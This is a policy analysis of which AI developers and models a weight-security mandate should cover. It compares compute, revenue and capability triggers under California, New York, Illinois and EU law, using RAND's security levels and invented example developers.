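# Which AI developers and models a security mandate should cover

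## What a security mandate protects, and the two ways its scope can go wrong

A security mandate is a law that requires AI developers to protect their models, and the secrets behind them, against theft or tampering to a set standard. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have parts of such a law. Any security mandate needs a trigger, the test that decides which developers and models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model, or the revenue of the firm that trained it. The obvious alternative is to test what the model can do. Whether any of these is a good trigger depends on what the mandate protects and what the protection costs.

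### What a thief gets

The main asset a security mandate protects is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights of leading models fill terabytes of storage, but they are still files, and anyone who gains access to them can copy them.

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed some thirty experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study that gave this field most of its vocabulary. Its case for guarding the weights first is largely economic. To build a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its day, a developer needs computing power, data and training techniques. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids all of this, but still needs computers to run the model and its architecture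 (the plan of how the numbers fit together), which may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

The stolen copy also lacks most of its developer's safeguards. A company that sells access over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can screen requests, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it can't recall the copy. The weights do carry a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove it with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, except that the stolen weights could have none of the mitigations a legitimate publisher might add.

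It is hard to say how often this happens. According to the same report, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, pointing to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. But the thin public record is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state operations they knew about had never become public.

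Besides a model's finished weights, attackers may want its checkpoints and the methods used to train it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from partway through training or from before release. It can be worse to lose than the finished model, since the developer may not yet have trained it to refuse harmful requests. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal training methods, which are hard to protect because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. The Security Level 5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with the leading labs. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also protects what goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and what comes out, which a rival could use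 for distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one).

A mandate will probably still centre on weights because, as RAND explains, they are easier to secure than an architecture. The weights are a multi-terabyte file that few people need to read in full, so a firm can restrict access to them. Many engineers have to know the architecture, and it is small enough to memorise.

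### Five levels of protection

RAND defines each of its five security levels by the attacker it should stop, and each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

- SL1 stops amateurs, along with more practised hackers who attack everyone at once and nobody in particular.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who put moderate effort into an opportunistic attack.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
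- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied without gaps, while SL4 requires different kinds of measures. At SL4, the developer keeps the weights on isolated storage, behind hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit works because the weights are large. At 100 kilobytes a second, a terabyte takes nearly four months to transfer. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security, since a state attacker probably knows of software flaws that nobody else has found. SL5 requires eight layers, a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most restricted secrets. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible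 and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community.

The Task Force's draft, dated March 2026, describes the opponent at this level as the equivalent of about 1,000 specialists working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. To defend against such an opponent, Thiergart and colleagues prescribe a network with no outside connection, buildings that follow the US rules for rooms holding classified intelligence, and enclaves for the weights, each confined to one facility. They concede that this last restriction may make training a model across several sites infeasible, which would be a serious problem for a lab that now works that way.

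The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. But by default, SL5 seems likely to arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The best available cost estimate is from Nevo, one of the RAND study's authors, who writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would take "tens of billions in funding". Nevo has in mind government-owned sites that several parties share, at the end of a national programme whose first push would last two to three years, so the figure gives an order of magnitude but not what one firm would pay. SL5 also requires counterintelligence and secure locations, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues only a government can supply. Private firms therefore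 could not comply on their own with a mandate that simply ordered them to reach SL5.

### What current laws require

The American state laws are modest compared with those demands. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The developer must then do what it has announced or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). But the developer chooses what to promise and the clause sets no minimum, so one that announced SL2 and delivered it would comply.

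New York followed the same pattern. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires the framework "in detail" but repeats the clause on unreleased weights almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does the same. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including compliance with its own framework, so a developer whose framework makes only weak commitments may well pass.

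The wording is also unclear, because neither New York nor Illinois defines "unreleased". If it means weights that nobody has published, the clause covers every closed model. If it means models that are not yet on the market, the clause stops covering a closed model the day it goes on sale, even though thieves would still want its weights.

Even more oddly, California, New York and Illinois count the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept quiet about it, the theft alone would not trigger a report in any of the three states.

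Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes further by obliging providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (by default, those trained with more than 10^25 operations) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, partly defines "adequate". Kodama and Chen explain that signatories name the attackers they intend to stop, who must include at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This minimum is close to SL3. Signatories must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been harmed. A firm that declines to sign must show that it complies by other adequate means.

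The EU imposes a real security duty, though its minimum does not extend to state attackers, while the three American states require developers to publish commitments and keep them. The American scope tests fit that purpose. The title of Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes California's act as a disclosure law, and the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds substantially the same core requirements in all three states. New York's legislature stated in its act that it intended "to create more transparency". When it amended the act in 2026, it replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. That is sensible enough for a publishing duty, since firms get one set of paperwork and small ones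 escape most of it. The EU threshold triggers a security duty, but it also triggers model evaluation, risk management and incident reporting, and nobody set it by asking which models a state would want to steal.

A misplaced line would do much more harm in a security mandate than in a disclosure law. That is the objection to reusing these lines, even though it would be convenient because developers already know which side they are on and regulators already have the definitions. A firm that a disclosure law covers by mistake has to write a document and review it once a year, while one that an SL4 mandate covers by mistake has to rebuild its data centres and slow its research. A disclosure law that misses a developer deprives the public of some information, which a later amendment can recover, but if a security mandate misses a developer whose weights are then stolen, no amendment can recover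 them.

### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and a rule for telling them apart

Over-inclusion means covering developers or models that do not warrant the duty, and under-inclusion means missing those that do. Under a simple rule, a developer warrants the duty when the expected harm that protection prevents exceeds what the protection costs.

In symbols, let *p*₀ be the yearly chance that someone steals the weights under the developer's present security, *p*₁ the chance once the developer meets the mandate, *H* the harm a theft would do to everyone, the developer included, and *C* the yearly cost of the extra protection, counting lost research time. The mandate should cover the developer when

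(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*.

In an invented example, a lab faces a 4 per cent yearly chance of theft, which the mandated security would cut to 1 per cent. A theft would do $10 billion of harm, and the security costs $200 million a year. The mandate would prevent 0.03 × $10 billion = $300 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs, so it should cover the lab. If a theft would do only $2 billion of harm, the benefit falls to $60 million a year and the mandate should not cover the lab. The two are equal when a theft would do $200 million ÷ 0.03, or about $6.7 billion, of harm.

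On the same numbers, covering the lab whose theft would do $2 billion of harm wastes $140 million a year, and missing the one whose theft would do $10 billion loses $100 million a year on average. The amounts are similar, but the waste shows up every year in the accounts of a firm that will complain about it, while the omission costs nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the theft happens. For that reason alone, political pressure will probably push the line towards under-inclusion.

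By the same rule, the lab might not buy the protection on its own. If $3 billion of the $10 billion would fall on the lab itself, its expected saving is $90 million a year, well below the $200 million cost. Nevo argues more generally that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. As an example, Nevo cites version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

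Cost is the best known of the four inputs, though the highest published figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and nobody knows the other three.

Counting past thefts cannot give the present chance of theft, *p*₀, because the public record contains almost none and there is good reason to think it is incomplete. Specialists disagree about the chance after protection, *p*₁. Some of those RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, *p*₁ is close to *p*₀ for state operations of that kind, and an expensive mandate adds very little protection against the attackers it is meant to stop.

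Harm (*H*) is the hardest of the three to estimate. RAND called the assessment of large-scale risks from a model a nascent field, and the loss of a military or strategic lead is hard to value in dollars. Harm also depends on which other models are available. If a comparable model is free to download, a thief gains little by stealing this one, and *H* shrinks even though the developer has done nothing. That could happen within months of a law taking effect.

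A working trigger is therefore a proxy for a calculation that no regulator can carry out. An official can look up or measure training compute, revenue and test results, and each is useful to the extent that it tracks *H* specifically.

The rule does not specify who pays. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew from them a principle of proportionality, that requirements should match both a firm's level of risk and its capacity to meet them. The two can conflict. A bill of $200 million is 1 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion, but two and a half times the revenue of one that takes in $80 million. If the smaller firm's model is dangerous enough, the rule still covers it, even though the firm cannot pay. Exempting the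 model because the firm is small would be under-inclusion, even if the motive is sympathetic. It may be better to move the model to a facility like the pilot ones in Nevo's plan, which could take in, at short notice, models found after training to be critical to secure.

### Six invented developers

The six developers below are invented. Applying each trigger to all six shows which developers it covers. Training compute is given in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

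| Developer (invented) | Money | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $20bn revenue | Flagship at 3×10^26 FLOP; a smaller, nearly as capable model at 5×10^25 |
| Start-up | No revenue; $1.2bn a year on research | First training run, at 2×10^26 |
| Efficient lab | $80m revenue; $150m a year on research | Distilled model at 2×10^25 that matches last year's best |
| Large company | $50bn revenue; $300m a year on AI research | Unremarkable model at 2×10^25 |
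| Open-weight lab | $1bn revenue; $3bn a year on research | Model at 2×10^26, weights published |
| Biology group | Not specified | Biological sequence model at 10^24 |

Three of them are fairly easy to place. The mandate should cover the large lab and both its models, because a thief would want the smaller one nearly as much, and it would probably be cheaper to run. The mandate should also cover the start-up, assuming its first run produces a model roughly as capable as that much computation usually yields. Having no customers doesn't make its weights less attractive to a thief. The mandate should not cover the large company. It could easily afford the protection, but a thief could get an equally good model elsewhere with less trouble, so the spending would prevent almost no harm.

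The efficient lab is a harder case because its model is a year behind the frontier. Whether that makes the model harmless depends on how dangerous last year's best model was and on whether anyone has since published an equally capable one. The lab also has the least money of the five firms to spend on security.

What a mandate protects at the open-weight lab changes when the lab publishes its model. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model, so the published weights no longer need guarding. Before publication, the lab holds a checkpoint that a thief might want early, and it holds its training methods both before and after.

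The biology group is the difficult case. Its model works on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins, and would be no use to someone who wanted a general-purpose assistant or a hacking tool. It is far smaller than the other groups' models by almost any measure. Whether its theft could do great harm is a question about biology, and the model's size is very little help in answering it.

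## Training compute thresholds: how they work and whom they catch

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all rely at least partly on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute that triggers their rules. Such thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts.

### Estimating the number

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

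training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies every weight by an input and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, so the formula includes only the active weights for those models.

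A hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25 FLOP of training compute, about 4 per cent below a threshold of 10^26. If the developer then adds 10 per cent more compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well, the total rises to 1.056×10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

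An outsider who doesn't know a model's parameter count or the number of training tokens can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main early defence of using compute in regulation, gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, assumes they reach 20 to 60 per cent of it. The newer H100 chip also has two rated speeds, about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. An estimate based only on the number of H100s and the dates of the run can therefore vary sixfold. At 40 per cent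 of the 16-bit speed, the middle of Epoch AI's range, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days.

Heim and Koessler recommend calculating training compute from the model's design and data. They admit that there is no standard method but don't think the details are critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 10 per cent discrepancy equals less than a month of growth. Their reasoning is fair when crossing the threshold means notifying a regulator, but if it means paying for SL4, a firm at 9.6×10^25 FLOP will dispute even small differences in the calculation.

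### What counts towards the total

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, describe that stage. Later training also used little compute when they wrote, usually about 1 per cent of the pre-training amount and at most 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. The invented model stays under 10^26 with 1 per cent added but exceeds it with 14 per cent. Measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would also be a great burden, especially as other firms do much of the fine-tuning.

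These reasons are weaker now, at least for a security mandate. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, its error in predicting text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, which are skills a thief would want. Labs have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning since 2024. Re-measuring is a burden, but a mandate could limit it by counting only the computation the original developer does.

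California's act takes roughly this approach, counting the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The invented model is a frontier model under California's rule but not under Heim and Koessler's. The same ambiguity affects published figures. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Only a separate post on X established that this included reinforcement learning, according to a forum comment (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

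The EU goes further and counts synthetic data, text that a model generates for use in training. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes any computation intended to improve the model before deployment, and gives synthetic data generation as an example. Suppose 10 trillion of the invented model's 40 trillion training tokens were generated by another model of the same size. Generating text takes two operations per weight per token, so this adds 2 × (4×10^11) × 10^13 = 8×10^24 FLOP, or 8 per cent of the training run. That puts the invented model over 10^26 without any reinforcement learning. If the developer then trains five models on the same text, the rule also has to specify whether the full 8×10^24 FLOP counts towards each one.

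Failed runs are easier to deal with. Suppose the developer abandons a first attempt a third of the way through, after 3.2×10^25 FLOP. If it then starts from scratch, the weights a thief could copy contain nothing from that attempt, and a security mandate has no reason to count its compute. If the second attempt starts from a checkpoint of the first, the earlier work is in the weights and should count.

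Compute is harder to count under continual learning, in which a developer keeps training a model after release. At 10^24 FLOP a month, the hypothetical model would cross 10^26 in the fifth month. But the EU recital refers to work done before deployment, so on a literal reading those months might never count. They also wouldn't count under a law that treated every monthly update as a new model starting from zero. For a security mandate, the sensible rule is to count all the compute that shaped the weights, including the training of any earlier model they were derived from, because a thief benefits from all of it.

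Even a good rule leaves some room for gaming. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game because a developer that uses less of it gets a weaker model. This is true of large cuts, but the developer of the invented model could drop from 40 to 37 trillion tokens, keep all its reinforcement learning, and finish at 9.84×10^25 with a model that is barely worse. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, give a reasonable answer in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*. They compare a threshold to a speed limit, which is just as arbitrary at 65 miles an hour as at 66, and expect most developers to be far enough from the line to know which side they are on. Still, the more it costs to comply with a mandate, the more models will probably finish just below its threshold.

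### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023. Companies training a model above it had to notify the government, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the weights. Weight security was therefore part of the threshold's first use, but the order set no standard for it. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The invented biology group, at 10^24, would have been over it.

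President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use its number. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces it from the order to California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar figure, along with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a clause covering distilled models. In March 2026 the legislature dropped the minimum and the clause and adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, also match California.

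Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider can try to rebut the presumption.

Heim and Koessler infer the reasons for each threshold from where the most advanced models stood in 2024, which they put between 10^25 and 10^26. The American threshold was above every known model. On their reading, a regulator who sets it there believes that no existing model is worrying yet but wants advance notice of the next generation, because its abilities are hard to predict. The European threshold was at the frontier. The AI Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above 10^25. A regulator who sets the threshold there has concluded that models of that class already need oversight.

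Maldonado is blunter and finds "no strong technical basis" for any of these definitions. The two accounts are compatible, since a number chosen for its distance from the best models of 2023 need not correspond to any particular danger. That distance also shrinks as models improve. In February 2025, Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first model estimated to exceed 10^26, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53, which adopted that figure.

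The American debate has since moved to a threshold of 10^25. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure.

### The case for compute as a first filter

The best argument for using compute in a security mandate is that developers know how much a training run will use before it begins. A thief can take a checkpoint partway through training, so the protection has to be in place before the run starts, when there is no model to test. A leading run takes tens of thousands of chips, and nobody commits that much hardware without planning the run in detail. Heim and Koessler also note that a developer expecting a compute-intensive run can set up strong security in advance.

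Outsiders can also check a developer's reported training compute. A data-centre operator knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can report this without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. A regulator might have to run its own tests on the model to verify a capability claim. The check on compute is rough, given the sixfold range, but it would expose a developer that reported a tenth of its real compute. It works less well when the developer owns the data centre, because the operator is not independent.

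A compute threshold also spares small firms without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing time costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26. These estimates are optimistic and exclude staff and all work before and after the main run. Even so, few start-ups or universities could pay $70 million.

Training compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to risk. More compute generally lowers a model's loss, a lower loss generally means greater capability, and greater capability generally means more risk. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". A common objection is that newer models gain much of their ability by computing for longer while they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Weil and colleagues reply that when two models use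 the same amount of computation to answer, the one trained with more compute still tends to do better.

For these reasons, defenders of compute thresholds mostly support them as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends using a threshold to trigger further scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned, calls thresholds in general "imperfect but necessary" and says lawmakers should be able to replace the metric a threshold uses as well as its value.

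Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the proxy used to filter models, the less burdensome and less final the resulting requirements should be. Compute is a suitable trigger for duties to notify, test and assess, and the protections a model needs can then depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler make an exception for precautions, including security, provided that a company can relax them once it shows that its model is safe enough.

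That exception works for passwords, access lists and staff vetting, and perhaps for most of SL3. It works badly for SL4 and above, because a firm that has already rebuilt a data centre recovers little of the money if a test then shows that its model is harmless. Compute alone should trigger SL4 only if a theft during those first months would be bad enough to justify occasionally rebuilding a data centre for a harmless model. That may be true of the very largest runs, but it is much harder to believe at 10^25.

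### How many models each line covers

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had an official figure above 10^25. They thought perhaps a handful more had exceeded 10^25, in addition to those publicly estimated to have done so.

Epoch AI published the standard projection of how many models will exceed the 10^26 threshold in May 2025. It first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment in hardware, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributes the other models below that run roughly as they were distributed from 2010 to 2024, adjusts for how many cluster near the top, and counts those above the threshold.

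| Date | Models above 10^26, median | Range between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Start of 2030 | over 200 | about 60 to 500 |

The low scenario assumes that investment levels off once the data centres already under construction are finished, and the high scenario assumes a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030. In the median case, more than 100 models will have passed even 10^27 by 2030.

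*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Its method is similar to that of the previous forecast, and its main data come from Epoch AI's database, so the two forecasts are not independent.

Epoch AI's figures are still the usual reference, and Maldonado relied on them when writing after Illinois had passed its act. They cover only publicly known, notable models, such as those that set a record or have many users, so they omit any model a lab has kept secret. They also count training runs rather than products, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that counted such versions separately would cover more models.

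The count of models above 10^26 may be too high. Labs usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. To find models above 10^25, for example, Epoch AI looked for any that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be above that threshold, then estimated their compute. IT之家 reports that outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. If they have also overestimated other labs' compute, fewer than 30 models may have crossed 10^26, although counting unreleased models would raise the number. A regulator could settle the question by requiring developers to report their compute.

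### Over-inclusion, and a line that moves

The objection to a fixed threshold is that it covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP of training compute to go from the frontier in 2025 to about average among notable models in 2030. Maldonado calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes the same complaint about 10^25. In October 2026 he wrote that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which uses that threshold, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which would put them near 10^27, and that the costs could give richer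 labs an edge over smaller ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic replies that the lower threshold may well affect it more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently.

Falling prices support Sacks on this point. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the run that cost $7 million in 2024 costs about $3 million now, and the $70 million run will cost about $10 million in 2030. A firm that can pay $3 million for a training run may not be able to pay $200 million a year for security, the cost in the earlier hypothetical example, so 10^25 can't be the only trigger for SL4.

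The growth in model counts exaggerates the burden in one respect, because a large lab may train a dozen of the more than 200 models, and all of its models can share the buildings, networks and staff that account for much of the cost of high security. The cumulative count also includes old models that their developers may since have published or deleted. For a security mandate, the number of developers above the threshold would be more useful than the number of models, and Epoch AI lists it as a subject for future work.

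The usual reply to the objection is that the threshold can move. A regulator can raise it from time to time, or the law can define it relative to the largest training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Heim and Koessler describe both options. Epoch AI's projection suggests that a relative threshold would limit the number of models covered. In the median scenario, 235 models in all have passed 10^26 by 2030, but only 11 of the models released that year have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the high scenario, 56 of that year's models do.

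A relative line has two problems. A developer would need to know the size of the largest run, which is probably a competitor's secret, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the line. The more serious problem is that models fall out of coverage without becoming any safer. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 and the line is a tenth of that, 10^26. A model trained with 2×10^26 is covered. Two years later the largest run is 10^28 and the line is 10^27, so the developer may stop protecting the model, even though a thief would get the same model as before.

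Under the previous section's rule, raising the threshold is right when the harm from a theft, *H*, has fallen, for example because someone has published a comparable model or because society has become better at defending itself. Another lab training a bigger model does not by itself reduce *H*. Improving algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this leaves regulators in a dilemma, because more firms can afford to train a dangerous model, but lowering the threshold to cover them would burden more firms.

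### The large lab and the large company

The mandate should cover both of the hypothetical large lab's models, which a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would do. A threshold of 10^26 would cover the flagship, at 3×10^26, but miss the smaller model, at 5×10^25. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data is unlikely to change that, because it would have to double the smaller model's total.

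The mandate should not cover the large company's model, trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude it. Under a threshold of 10^25, the company would have to spend $200 million a year on security, two-thirds as much as it spends on all its AI research, and it might be more sensible for it to stop training its own models.

So each fixed threshold misclassifies one of these two developers. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run classifies both correctly if the large lab's flagship is the largest, because it falls at 3×10^25, below the lab's smaller model and above the company's. But a larger run would raise the threshold. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 1.4×10^26 within a year and exclude the lab's smaller model.

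The large company and the efficient lab each trained their models with 2×10^25 FLOP, so no compute threshold, fixed or moving, can separate them. The lab's model matches last year's best.

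## How capable models end up below a compute threshold

The efficient lab is hypothetical, but real developers now train leading models below the American threshold. In the disclosure of 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that some of the Claude models the company trained with less than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier. Models below that line are not frontier models under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

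### What Anthropic disclosed

The disclosure covers only most of the released models, so the largest ones could be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the forum thread that backslashN started, thinks it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. The disclosure also leaves out unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, so a thief would probably want it most.

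The figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the line by leaving out the later stages of training. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Nesov, for example, had guessed 3×10^26 for the Opus 4 models, but now thinks they took about half as much hardware as that guess assumed, running in a slower number format, which would put them at roughly a quarter of the original estimate. David Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leading models, reported by EconoTimes, may be right for the very largest runs, but it is at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models.

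Kaplan expects capable models to fall below compute thresholds more often. 机器之心 reports that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without a training run above 10^26, even if it set no limit on the pace of its research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. A developer's total compute may therefore remain a good guide to what it can build, even when the size of its largest training run no longer is.

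If a law covers individual models, several of a lab's leading models can fall outside it. If it covers developers, one training run above the compute threshold brings in all the firm's models. Under California's act, a single large run makes a firm a frontier developer, but the framework it must publish applies only to its frontier models, those above the threshold. A security mandate should cover the developer, since an intruder who gets into the company's network can take any model there. It would still need to specify which weights to protect, or the lab would have to secure even its speech recogniser to SL4. If Kaplan's forecast comes true, some leading labs will have no run above the threshold, so a mandate that covers developers will miss them too.

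### Better algorithms

The most general way to end up below a compute threshold is to train more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that software progress is usually defined as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability, due to better algorithms and data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Models from 2023 and 2025 are hard to compare directly because they took largely different tests, and the old tests are too easy to separate the new models. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a single scale on which every model has a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, with a model's expected score depending on the gap between the two. This makes models comparable even if they never took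 the same test, which let the researchers estimate how much less training compute newer models needed to reach the same point on the scale.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years. The result depends heavily on *g*, and published estimates of *g* differ widely.

| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time to fall below 10^25 |
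|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 7.7×10^25 | 5.9×10^25 | almost 9 years |
| 6× | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 months |
| 16× | 6.3×10^24 | 3.9×10^23 | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest rate comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum essay that counts only improvements to the core learning algorithm. It finds less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. It counts distillation separately, along with longer context windows, which let a model work with more text at once.

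The highest rate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Some capability levels in its data imply that it falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year. A commenter found those figures reasonable for the compute needed to reach a benchmark score, but thought the method overstated progress in algorithms.

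For a security mandate, the relevant rate is how fast developers catch up, because the worry is that a smaller developer will reproduce last year's dangerous model below the compute threshold. It makes no difference to a thief whether the model needed little compute because of better algorithms or distillation. But benchmark scores can rise faster than real ability if developers train for the test, so I would not plan around 60×. Sixfold seems a sensible middle figure, with a real chance that the true rate is higher.

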